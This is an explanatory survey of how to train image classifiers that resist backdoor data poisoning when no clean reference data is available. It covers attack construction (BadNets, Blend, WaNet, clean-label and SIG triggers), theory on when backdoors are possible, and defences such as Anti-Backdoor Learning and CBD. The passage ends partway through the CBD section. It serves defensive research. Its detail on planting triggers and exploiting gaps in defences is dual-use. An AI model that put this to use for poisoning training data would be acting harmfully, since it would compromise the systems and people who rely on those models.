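# Training a backdoor-robust model from a poisoned dataset without clean reference data

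## What is the problem when none of the training data can be trusted?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an input, the model gives an output that an attacker chose. On other inputs it works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the danger with a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever they had a special sticker on them. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by slipping altered examples into its training data, a technique known as data poisoning.

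Many defences start from a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, calls this a standard assumption of the field. The problem is what a trainer can do without such a set, when any example in the dataset might be poisoned.

### Where untrusted data comes from

Modern training sets are often too large for anyone to check by hand. LAION-400M, a public collection of some 400 million captioned images, is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys one of these domains can replace the images that later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought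 control of 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images. The buyer cannot change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Attackers also have simpler ways to deliver poisoned data. In *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), Pu, Chen and colleagues imagine a company that buys face photographs from a supplier who wants to hijack the recognition system trained on them. In one scenario in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the victim downloads a poisoned dataset that the attacker has published on a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face.

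Checking every image by eye is impractical at this scale. At two seconds an image, 400 million images would take one person about 25 years of nonstop work. Even careful inspection does not always help, as the attacks below show.

### Loss and features

The running example is CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of the research. It has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplane, bird and horse, and another 10,000 for testing. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, so a rate of 5% means 2,500 altered images and a rate of 0.3% means 150.

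A neural network for this task passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The final layer produces ten probabilities, one per class. The numbers that go into this final layer are the image's features, or its feature representation. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 of them, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. After training, images of the same class tend to lie near one another in this space even when their pixels have little in common, which is why some defences use the features to search for poisoned images.

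Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the example's label. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A blind guess among ten classes gives the label a probability of 0.1 and a loss of 2.30, and a confident mistake that gives the label only 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. The training program goes through the images in small batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to lower the loss. One pass through the whole set is called an epoch.

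This calculation uses whatever label the dataset gives, right or wrong, so a false label changes the weights just as a true one does. It may even change them more, because the examples that a network currently gets wrong have the most influence on the next update (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*).

### How altered data plants the rule

Suppose the attacker wants triggered images to come out as "airplane", which makes airplane the target class. The attacker takes a picture x of, say, a horse and computes

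x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here t is the trigger pattern, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The trigger replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image needs a mask with nine ones and 1,015 zeros. Values in between mix the two pixels. With m = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under a black trigger pixel becomes 180, a change few people would notice. The attacker then changes the label from horse to airplane, repeats this for 2,499 more images and hands over the dataset.

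The victim now trains in the usual way. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, describe the result as two tasks in one. Written as an average over the N training images, the quantity that training minimises is

(1/N) · [ sum of losses on the clean images + sum of losses on the poisoned images ]

In the example, the first sum has 47,500 terms and trains the network to recognise objects. The second has 2,500 terms and trains it to answer "airplane" when the patch is present. The training program adds all 50,000 losses together. Only someone who knows which images the attacker altered can separate the two sums, and a defender who knew this could solve the problem by deleting those images.

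The network learns the trigger because nothing else in the images explains the false labels. A horse with a patch looks like thousands of other horses labeled "horse", but the patch predicts the label "airplane" in all 2,500 mislabeled images. An attack needs very few poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks succeeded almost every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) worked with about 600,000 face photographs. Adding 57 with a particular pair of sunglasses pasted on made the recognition system identify over 90% of faces in those glasses as the person the attacker had chosen.

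### The standard attacks

The horse labelled "airplane" belongs to a dirty-label attack, which adds the trigger to images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Four attacks of this kind recur throughout the literature:

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a small fixed patch on the image.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint picture over the whole image, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon. This is the formula above with the same small value of m at every pixel.
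- The input-aware attack (IAB), which Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, introduced, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image is not meant to work on another.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds no pattern at all and bends the image slightly, always in the same way. Further images with a randomly disturbed bend keep their correct labels, so that the network learns only the exact warp.

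Anyone who looks at the horse in a dirty-label attack can see that its label is wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images of the target class and leaving their labels correct. The attacker puts the trigger on airplanes during training, and later on a horse to have it classified as an airplane. But the network is less likely to learn the trigger, because it can predict the label from the airplane itself. Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets patch this way, and even with the patch on a quarter of the target class's images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

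There are two well-known ways round this. The label-consistent attack (CLB) of Turner and colleagues first distorts the airplane so that a network finds it hard to recognise but a person does not, and then adds the trigger. The network relies on the trigger because the rest of the image has become less useful. SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds a faint sine-wave pattern of vertical stripes and compensates for the lack of false labels by poisoning more images. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened rapidly when it covered less than 20% of the target class. In CIFAR-10, 20% of a class would be 1,000 images, or 2% of the dataset. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the dataset, because the target class contains only 10% of the images.

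### Who controls what, and who knows what

The attacker can alter images in the dataset or insert new ones and, in a dirty-label attack, set their labels, but cannot tamper with the training program, the network or its weights. In the original versions of BadNets, IAB and WaNet, the attacker also ran the training, so researchers who study data poisoning have to adapt these attacks. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025), for instance, applies WaNet's warp to the dataset only once, before training begins.

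Papers differ on what the attacker knows. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker knows only the dataset, though they also test one who is aware of their defence. Turner and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full architecture and training procedure, reasoning that most people use the same standard ones. The second assumption is safer for a defender, and an attacker who also knows the defence can design the poison to get past it.

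The defender fully controls training, including the network's architecture, the loss, the schedule (how long to train and with what step size), and whether to train extra networks or leave images out. The defender can also inspect every image and label, but has no clean reference set, however small. The defender does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target class, or whether an attack took place at all. This last unknown matters because a method that always discards a fixed share of the data will damage a clean dataset.

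Even a small set of clean reference data would help a good deal. The defender in *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned images, knows no more about the attack but has a few clean labelled samples. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were dirty-label poisons. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

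A person cannot reliably certify an image as clean if the trigger is a slight warp or a faint overlay, so checking a few hundred random images by hand does not guarantee a clean reference set. It might work for BadNets. A random sample is also unlikely to be clean by chance. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a random draw of 500 images contains at least one poisoned image about 78% of the time, and at 5% it contains 25 on average. Defences for this setting therefore have to replace clean data with something else, usually an assumption about how poisoned examples behave during training.

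### Repair and screening are different problems

Much of the research on backdoors covers a different situation, in which the defender receives a finished model from somebody else. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed work after training, while 33% work during it. A defender can repair a finished model by pruning or retraining parts of the network, but typically needs clean examples to avoid ruining it. Other methods leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs at run time. STRIP, for example, overlays each incoming image with various clean ones and flags it if the prediction never changes. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction between training-time and post-training defences for language models.

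A trainer has one advantage over both because the poisoned examples are in the dataset, mixed in with the rest, whereas the recipient of a finished model may never see one. If the trainer can find and remove them, the model will have no backdoor to repair.

### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the finished model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that it assigns to the target class. When the target class is "airplane", ASR excludes triggered airplanes because that label is correct for them, which leaves 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a ResNet-18 without any defence on a BadNets-poisoned CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Its clean accuracy was 93.8%, and it classified all 9,000 triggered images as airplanes, an ASR of 100%.

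A good defence preserves accuracy on clean images and brings the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero. The ASR rarely reaches exactly zero, because even a model without a backdoor sometimes mistakes an image for the target class, such as a bird for an airplane. If a model is wrong on 6% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR will be about 0.7%.

When a defence works by filtering the data, two more figures describe the filter. Recall is the share of poisoned examples it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. A filter that flags 2,450 of 2,500 poisoned images and 4,750 of 47,500 clean ones has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 10%. It leaves 50 poisoned images in the dataset, and Li and colleagues report that several powerful attacks still succeed with 50 or 100. If the poisoning rate is 0.3%,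 a filter with the same recall and false positive rate catches 147 of the 150 poisoned images but also removes 4,985 clean ones, so about 97% of the images it removes are clean.

Researchers can calculate all four figures because they planted the poison themselves, but a defender in the field cannot. Recall and the false positive rate require a list of the poisoned images, ASR requires the trigger, and exact clean accuracy requires trusted test images. Accuracy on a held-back part of the suspect data will look fine whether or not the model has a backdoor. So if a defence depends on a threshold, or a guess at how much of the data to discard, the defender has to choose that number without being able to check whether it worked.

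## Is the problem solvable without extra assumptions?

The problem generally cannot be solved without extra assumptions, because a dataset in which an attacker planted a pattern can be identical to one in which the pattern occurs naturally. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, a defence cannot distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Every defence therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack.

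### Two worlds, one dataset

Suppose 250 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 cat pictures contain a small white square, and no other picture does. This could have happened in two ways.

In the first world, a clean-label attacker stamped the square on 250 ordinary cat pictures. In the second world, nobody tampered with anything, but some owners hang a white tag on their cat's collar, and nobody does this to other animals.

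The finished model receives a blurry picture of a small animal with a white square on it. Apart from the square, the animal looks slightly more like a dog than a cat. The right answer is "dog" in the first world, because the attacker pasted the square on, but "cat" in the second, because the square is a tag and only cats wear tags.

The training algorithm's only input is the dataset, which is identical in both worlds. So it produces the same model in both or, if it makes random choices, the same models with the same probabilities. Let q be the probability that the model answers "cat" to the blurry picture. The probability of an error is then q in the first world and 1 − q in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. A better algorithm can change which world has the higher error probability, but it cannot bring both below a half. More data from the same source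 does not help, because it could have come from either world.

A clean reference set would help. If 5% of cats wear tags, a random sample of 100 trustworthy cat pictures has only about a 0.6% chance of containing no tags, so a sample without tags would be strong evidence of an attack.

Dirty-label attacks raise the same difficulty. Suppose a dataset contains speed-limit signs with a strip of tape across them, all labelled "no limit". An attacker could have added the tape and changed the labels. Or road crews could use tape to cancel a sign, in which case the labels are right and the model should learn them. Someone who knows about road signs can judge which is more likely, but that knowledge is not in the dataset.

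Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a theorem. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the trained model towards "cat". Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

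A given defence may still work on a given dataset, because some worlds are more likely than others and some mistakes do less harm. For example, a trainer could decide to ignore white squares. In the first world, the model would be safe. In the second, it would lose a clue about 5% of cats, most of which it would recognise anyway. But the trainer would have to know to ignore white squares in particular, since a model that ignored every pattern that predicts a label would have nothing left to learn.

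### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one they can tie to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "has cat ears" or "has a red square in the corner". Its support is the set of training images that have the property. To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data, each containing a fraction α of the whole. For each image they record the margin, which is the network's raw score for the image's label minus its highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when the training subset contained exactly k such images, not counting the image under test. The strength of the feature at k is

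s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more training image with the feature raises the margin. In a trial with a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, the margin on images with the square rose steadily as k increased, while the margin on other images stayed flat.

The formal assumption is that, at k = αp, the strength of a trigger appearing in p training images exceeds that of every other feature with the same support size by at least δ > 0. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a successful attack needs g(0) to be low and g(p) to be high, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. That is consistent with their view of backdoors, but it doesn't help a trainer whose attacker uses the weaker trigger.

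Computing s(k) directly requires knowing which images have the feature, and the defender is trying to find exactly that out. The researchers get round this with datamodels, an existing technique that predicts the margin on an image z from the list of images used in training:

margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all training images i in the subset

The weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on image i improves the model's performance on image z. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that a feature's strength is approximately the average weight that images with the feature have for one another, minus the average weight that all other images have for them. Images that share a strong feature therefore improve performance on one another far more than the rest of the dataset does. If the gap δ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error, the best-scoring group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned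 images.

In practice the defender does not know p and an exact search would take too long, so the method uses an approximate search, which the proof does not cover. It tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and swaps images in and out for as long as the group's score improves. Images that often end up in the final groups get a high score themselves, and the defender deletes the 10% of images with the highest scores and trains again.

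The researchers tested the strongest-feature method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, half of them clean-label, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 16% to 99% without a defence and from 0.8% to 3.6% with this one, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Another defence, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the attacks. On two clean-label attacks that did not distort the images first, the ASR was 10% and 26% with inverse self-paced learning, against about 3.5% with the strongest-feature method. The latter requires training 100,000 small networks for each dataset, which took about a day on 16 data-centre graphics processors.

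In one of the eight experiments, the assumption was false at first. The poisoning rate was 5%, so a random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Using subsets with 30% of the data raised this to 99%.

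The researchers also deleted 20% of the data in this experiment, because they knew it contained more poison. A defender would have to guess both how much to delete and how large to make the subsets.

The assumption may also fail when the attacker has modest aims, because a trigger that works a third of the time may be weaker than the strongest natural feature and still be worth planting. A more conspicuous trigger is also not always a stronger feature. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves for a simplified linear model that an attack's effect peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines, and shows the same pattern in a ResNet-18.

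### When does a learning problem have room for a backdoor?

A network can learn a backdoor only if it has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalised this idea for binary classification in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. In their setup, the trainer chooses a classifier from a fixed set H, such as all linear classifiers, by minimising errors on the training data. One classifier in H, h\*, labels every input correctly. The attacker mounts a dirty-label attack with a patch that does not change an example's true label.

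Manoj and Blum's central definition is memorization capacity. It is the largest number k of disjoint input sets such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in H produces those labels and still agrees with h\* on ordinary data with probability 1. To measure vulnerability to backdoors, they consider only sets that the attacker can produce by patching examples of the non-target class.

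They prove that a successful attack exists if this capacity is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once.

Linear classifiers give a simple example. In scans of handwritten digits, a corner pixel may be black in every image. The classifier's weight for that pixel then has no effect on clean data and can take any value, so an attacker can use a lit pixel there as a trigger. More generally, if inputs have d coordinates but the clean data occupies only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the data.

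The capacity can also be zero. This happens, for instance, with linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, if the data fills a convex region around the origin. Any change to the boundary then mislabels some ordinary inputs.

Filling the space does not always rule out backdoors, though. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true label switches once, but the trainer allows classifiers with up to seven switches. A classifier can use two spare switches to flip the label of a single point, which is too small a region to affect accuracy. The six spare switches therefore leave room for at least three backdoors.

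Later theory also links backdoors to directions in which the clean data varies little or not at all. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) derived bounds on how a model poisoned with a fixed trigger performs on clean and triggered inputs. If the clean data does not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily faint and still work. In the linear model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, the attacker's best direction is the one in which the clean data varies least.

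Manoj and Blum do not calculate the capacity of a neural network, but the success of so many attacks suggests that ordinary networks have plenty. Shrinking a network until no capacity is left would defend it at the expense of accuracy. Many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out, and a network needs capacity to learn those too.

The theory also shows how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. The sufficient number is of the order of

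(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

V is the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of complexity equal to the size of the largest set of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The attack may fail on a share ε of triggered inputs, and δ is now the probability that the whole attack fails. The formula does not depend on the number of clean examples, so a trainer cannot count on diluting the poison with more clean data.

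Results on handwritten digits in Li and Liu's *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) are mostly consistent with this. With 120 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 86% in a training set of 4,000 and 84% in one of 6,000. With 200, it was 99% in sets of 4,000 and 10,000, but only 69% in the smallest set, which had 2,000 images.

### Filtering and robust training

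Manoj and Blum define the robust loss as the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong under at least one allowed patch. Adversarial training tries to minimise this loss. On a clean dataset it can succeed, and the resulting classifier resists every allowed patch. With enough poisoned examples, the training goals conflict, because the classifier must still label a clean horse as a horse after the attacker's patch is added, but the poisoned examples are patched horses labelled "airplane". A high robust loss is therefore a warning that the data contains a backdoor. In a small trial on handwritten digits, the robust loss on the training set rose with the share of poisoned examples.

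Manoj and Blum's other main result connects two tasks: filtering the dataset well enough that adversarial training on the remainder gives a robust classifier, and producing a robust classifier by any means. They prove that a method for either task can be turned into a method for the other. Going from filtering to robust training works if at most a third of the data is poisoned, and the reverse works if at most a sixth is. A training method that reliably keeps backdoors out can therefore be used to build a filter, even if it never deletes an example. The result is about how much data the methods need, and it extends to computing time only where the trainer can minimise the robust loss efficiently.

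These guarantees are consistent with the two-worlds argument because the trainer in this model knows the full set of possible patches and knows that none changes the true label. In the cat example, that trainer would already know that a white square is not evidence of a cat.

### A race between the trigger and the real features

Li and Liu study how a network comes to learn the trigger, using a two-layer convolutional network and a simplified kind of image. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains one of K useful features. A dirty-label attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger in p of the n training images. The network starts from small random weights, and the researchers calculate how long it takes to pick up each pattern. Leaving out the factors common to both, and assuming that p is much smaller than n, the times are roughly

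time to learn the real features: K / ‖u‖³
time to learn the trigger: n / (p · ‖v‖³)

where ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the sizes of the feature and the trigger, measured as the lengths of their vectors. Each real feature appears in about n/K images and the trigger in p images, so the trigger has an advantage when there are many different features to learn. The network learns the trigger first if (‖v‖/‖u‖)³ is much larger than n/(pK).

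With 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned, and ten features, n/(pK) is 2, and the two learning times are equal when the trigger is about 1.3 times the size of a feature. With only 150 poisoned images, they are equal when the trigger is about 3.2 times the size. The formulas ignore constant factors, so only the trend is meaningful. In this model, the fewer images the trigger appears in, the stronger it must be for networks to learn poisoned examples early, which matters for every defence that relies on such early learning.

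Li and Liu also argue that a trigger is essentially different from a spurious feature, which is a pattern that occurs with a label but has no real connection to it. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered images are few, have false labels, and all come from outside the target class. The false labels and the images' original classes are real differences, but a trainer must already know which labels are right to use them. Rarity alone does not identify an attack, because natural features can be rare too.

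### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that a defender can, in certain cases, remove a backdoor without detecting it. The proof applies to a different setting, in which the defender receives a finished model from an untrusted developer, can query it at will, and can draw samples from the true, unpoisoned distribution.

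Some of their methods use no samples, but these require inputs spread uniformly over a convex region and labels close to a linear or polynomial function. The linear method estimates the correct output for an input x\* by picking two random points on a line with x\*, querying the model at both and extrapolating. It repeats this many times and takes the median. Each point is individually uniformly random, so it rarely lands on an input that the attacker has corrupted.

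Photographs do not meet these conditions, and extrapolation magnifies errors. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the basic method can guarantee a given error in its answer only if the model's error on most inputs is about 61,000 times smaller. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that without assumptions about the distribution, this kind of repair cannot in general be more efficient than learning from fresh samples, which a trainer with only a poisoned dataset does not have.

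### The assumptions defences make

Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed the existing defences and found that each depends on an assumption that can fail. For example, some depend on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others depend on poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones, but in a clean-label attack they can.

Defences can also rely on seemingly opposite assumptions. Pu and colleagues build theirs on the observation that a backdoored model's predictions are more resistant to adversarial perturbation (small changes designed to alter the prediction) for poisoned images than for clean ones. They also describe an earlier defence that relies on poisoned images being more sensitive than clean ones to transformations. Both assumptions can hold because the disturbances differ, but a defender has to know which kind to use.

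The datasets in the table are hypothetical, but none of them is far-fetched.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | A plausible dataset in which it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples are a minority | Treats the larger group within a class as clean | A face dataset has 40 genuine photographs of one employee, and the attacker adds 60 |
| The network learns poisoned examples early | Flags the images whose loss falls first | Neat scans of digits, which a network learns almost at once, with a faint trigger on 0.3% of them |
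| Poisoned examples stand apart in the network's features | Looks for outliers or a second cluster in each class | The attacker adds realistic hats to some cats, and other cats in the dataset really do wear hats |
| The backdoor depends on wrong labels | Looks for labels that do not fit the image, or learns features without labels | A supplier photographs real cats in white tags and labels every picture correctly |
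| Poisoned examples are few in absolute number | Proves that a small number of altered examples cannot change a prediction | A collection of 400 million web images, 40,000 of them on lapsed domains that the attacker has bought |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | Deletes the images that help one another most | A picture agency supplied a third of the horse photographs, all with its logo in the corner, and the attacker's trigger is faint |
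| Predictions for poisoned examples withstand perturbation better | Perturbs each image and flags those whose prediction holds | Product photographs on plain backgrounds, so easy to classify that small changes rarely affect the clean ones either |

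## Do networks learn poisoned examples first?

Networks learn poisoned examples first under most of the standard attacks. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average training loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss fell faster on the poisoned images for all nine attacks. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, while the loss on clean images was still high.

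The early-learning assumption is that a network generally fits poisoned examples sooner than clean ones, so the loss on poisoned examples falls first. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, and several later defences rely on this assumption.

### Why the trigger is easy to learn

A network needs many features to recognise horses because no single arrangement of pixels appears in every picture of one. Some pictures show the whole animal from the side and others only a head. To classify the poisoned images in a BadNets attack as "airplane", the network needs only one filter that responds to the patch and has a strong connection to that class.

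The poisoned images also reinforce one another, because they change the weights in much the same direction. At a poisoning rate of 5%, an average batch of 128 images contains about six poisoned ones. An epoch has 391 batches, so the network gets 391 of these similar updates before it sees any horse image a second time. A higher poisoning rate should therefore make the network learn the poisoned images faster, as in Li and Liu's model, and the loss on BadNets images did fall faster at a rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

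The evidence is mixed. Networks took more than two epochs to learn the stripes of SIG and two attacks that work on the network's features. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Yanyao Shen and Sujay Sanghavi, which found that networks are more accurate on clean examples early in training. They reply that the study covered only simple BadNets attacks, but this does not resolve the conflict, because their own networks learned BadNets within two epochs.

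Li and colleagues argue that networks tend to learn poisoned examples early and that attackers depend on this, because an attack with a hard-to-learn trigger will either fail or need much more poison. This is usually true, but there can be exceptions. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, gave random labels to some of the poisoned images in a Blend attack. During the first 30 epochs, the network was often less certain about the poisoned images than about the clean ones. Even with random labels on half of the poisoned images, the attack succeeded 65% of the time on an undefended model, compared with almost every time for a normal Blend attack. Very low poisoning rates and cover samples, which carry the trigger with a correct label, can also weaken the early signal.

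### How Anti-Backdoor Learning works

Training for a few epochs and then throwing out the images with the lowest loss is an unreliable defence. The curves show averages, and some poisoned images still have a high loss when the average is low. Many clean images are also easy to fit. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

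ABL widens the gap by changing the loss. In place of the cross-entropy CE, the early part of training minimises

sign(CE − γ) · CE

where γ is a threshold, set to 0.5, and the sign is +1 if CE is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. Li and colleagues call this local gradient ascent.

If a clean picture of a horse has a loss of 0.8, the sign is +1 and training lowers the loss as usual. If the loss falls to 0.4, the sign becomes −1. Training then minimises the negative of the cross-entropy, now −0.4, which pushes the loss back up. The loss ends up hovering around 0.5, where the network gives the picture's label a probability of about 61%.

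If the loss on a horse with a patch and the label "airplane" has fallen to 0.02, the sign is also −1, so the formula pushes this loss up too, but much more weakly. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's raw score for the label is p − 1, where p is the label's probability. Its size is 0.33 at a loss of 0.4 but only 0.02 at a loss of 0.02, about 17 times smaller. Meanwhile, any poisoned images still above the threshold keep strengthening the rule that all poisoned images share. Li and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that the loss on poisoned images falls too fast for the threshold to stop it.

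With this loss, all 500 lowest-loss images in the same BadNets test were poisoned. The poisoned share also rose from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and from 21% to 100% on a subset of ImageNet. Higher thresholds widened the gap in loss further but made training less stable.

The original procedure for CIFAR-10 took 100 epochs:

1. Train on the whole dataset for 20 epochs with the modified loss.
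2. Rank the images by loss and isolate the lowest 1%, or 500 images.
3. Train for 60 epochs with the ordinary loss on all 50,000 images, including the isolated ones, to recover clean accuracy.
4. Train for a final 20 epochs, with a very small step size, to minimise the average loss on the other 49,500 images minus the average loss on the isolated 500.

The last step is unlearning. Because of the minus sign, it raises the loss on the isolated images until the network stops giving them the attacker's label.

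### Why isolating 1% can be enough

At a poisoning rate of 10%, 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images remain in the training set after the isolation step. When Li and colleagues deleted the other 500 and retrained from scratch, the ASR was still 100%. Unlearning those 500 images instead reduced it to 3.0%.

The difference is that all 5,000 images depend on the same rule. To stop classifying the 500 isolated images as airplanes, the network has to weaken the connection between the patch and the label, which affects every other image with a patch. The remaining 4,500 images strengthen that connection, but they make up only 9% of the first average in step 4, while the isolated images make up all of the second. The pressure against the rule is therefore about 11 times the pressure for it. By the same reasoning, isolating images with one trigger would do little to weaken a second, unrelated trigger.

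This advantage shrinks as the poisoning rate rises. When half the dataset was poisoned, ABL still reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5%, but left Blend at 27% and the input-aware attack at 26%. At 70% poisoning, those two attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

In the main tests, on ten attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, ABL cut the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, slightly above the undefended models' 83.6% but below the 89.1% that the same small network reached when trained on clean data. These were strong results for 2021. Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method that used 5% of clean data, left an average ASR of 20%. But ABL was less effective against some attacks. Blend still succeeded 16% of the time, the input-aware attack 18%, and an attack that combines features of existing classes 30%. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to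 isolate because its overlay resembles natural patterns in clean photographs.

ABL doesn't check whether there was an attack. On a clean dataset it still isolates 500 images, the ones easiest for the network to learn, and then trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues reported that this reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.4%. Zhao and Wressnegger repeated the test with a ResNet-18 and found a drop from 94.6% to 83.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with smaller versions of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 62% to 37%. ABL's results against attacks also vary considerably between papers, but the loss of accuracy on clean data would be enough to deter a trainer who thinks an attack is unlikely.

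### Training a second network to differ from the first

ABL lets the network learn the backdoor and then tries to remove it. *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), which instead trains two networks and keeps only the second.

In CBD's causal argument, the attacker is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. The attacker both adds the patch to the image and changes the label. Statisticians can correct for a confounder if they know its value in every case, but a trainer does not know which images the attacker altered. CBD uses a deliberately backdoored network in place of this knowledge.

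The first network trains on the poisoned dataset in the ordinary way, but only for about five epochs. By then its loss on poisoned images is close to zero and its loss on clean images is not. The trainer freezes it at this point, so that it contains the trigger rule and only a rough version of everything else. (Later defences such as HARVEY and MeCa strengthen the backdoor further to make this signal clearer.)

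The second network then trains for 100 epochs. Each image x counts towards its loss with a weight of

w(x) = CE₁(x) / (CE₁(x) + CE₂(x))

where CE₁ and CE₂ are the image's cross-entropy under the first and second networks. Suppose a poisoned image has a loss of 0.02 under the first network and 2.30, the value of a blind guess, under the second. Its weight is 0.009, so the second network learns almost nothing from it. A clean image with a loss of 1.0 under the first network and 2.30 under the second has a weight of 0.30. The weights would not help if the second network had already learned the trigger, though. If the poisoned image had a loss of 0.02 under both networks, its weight would be 0.5.

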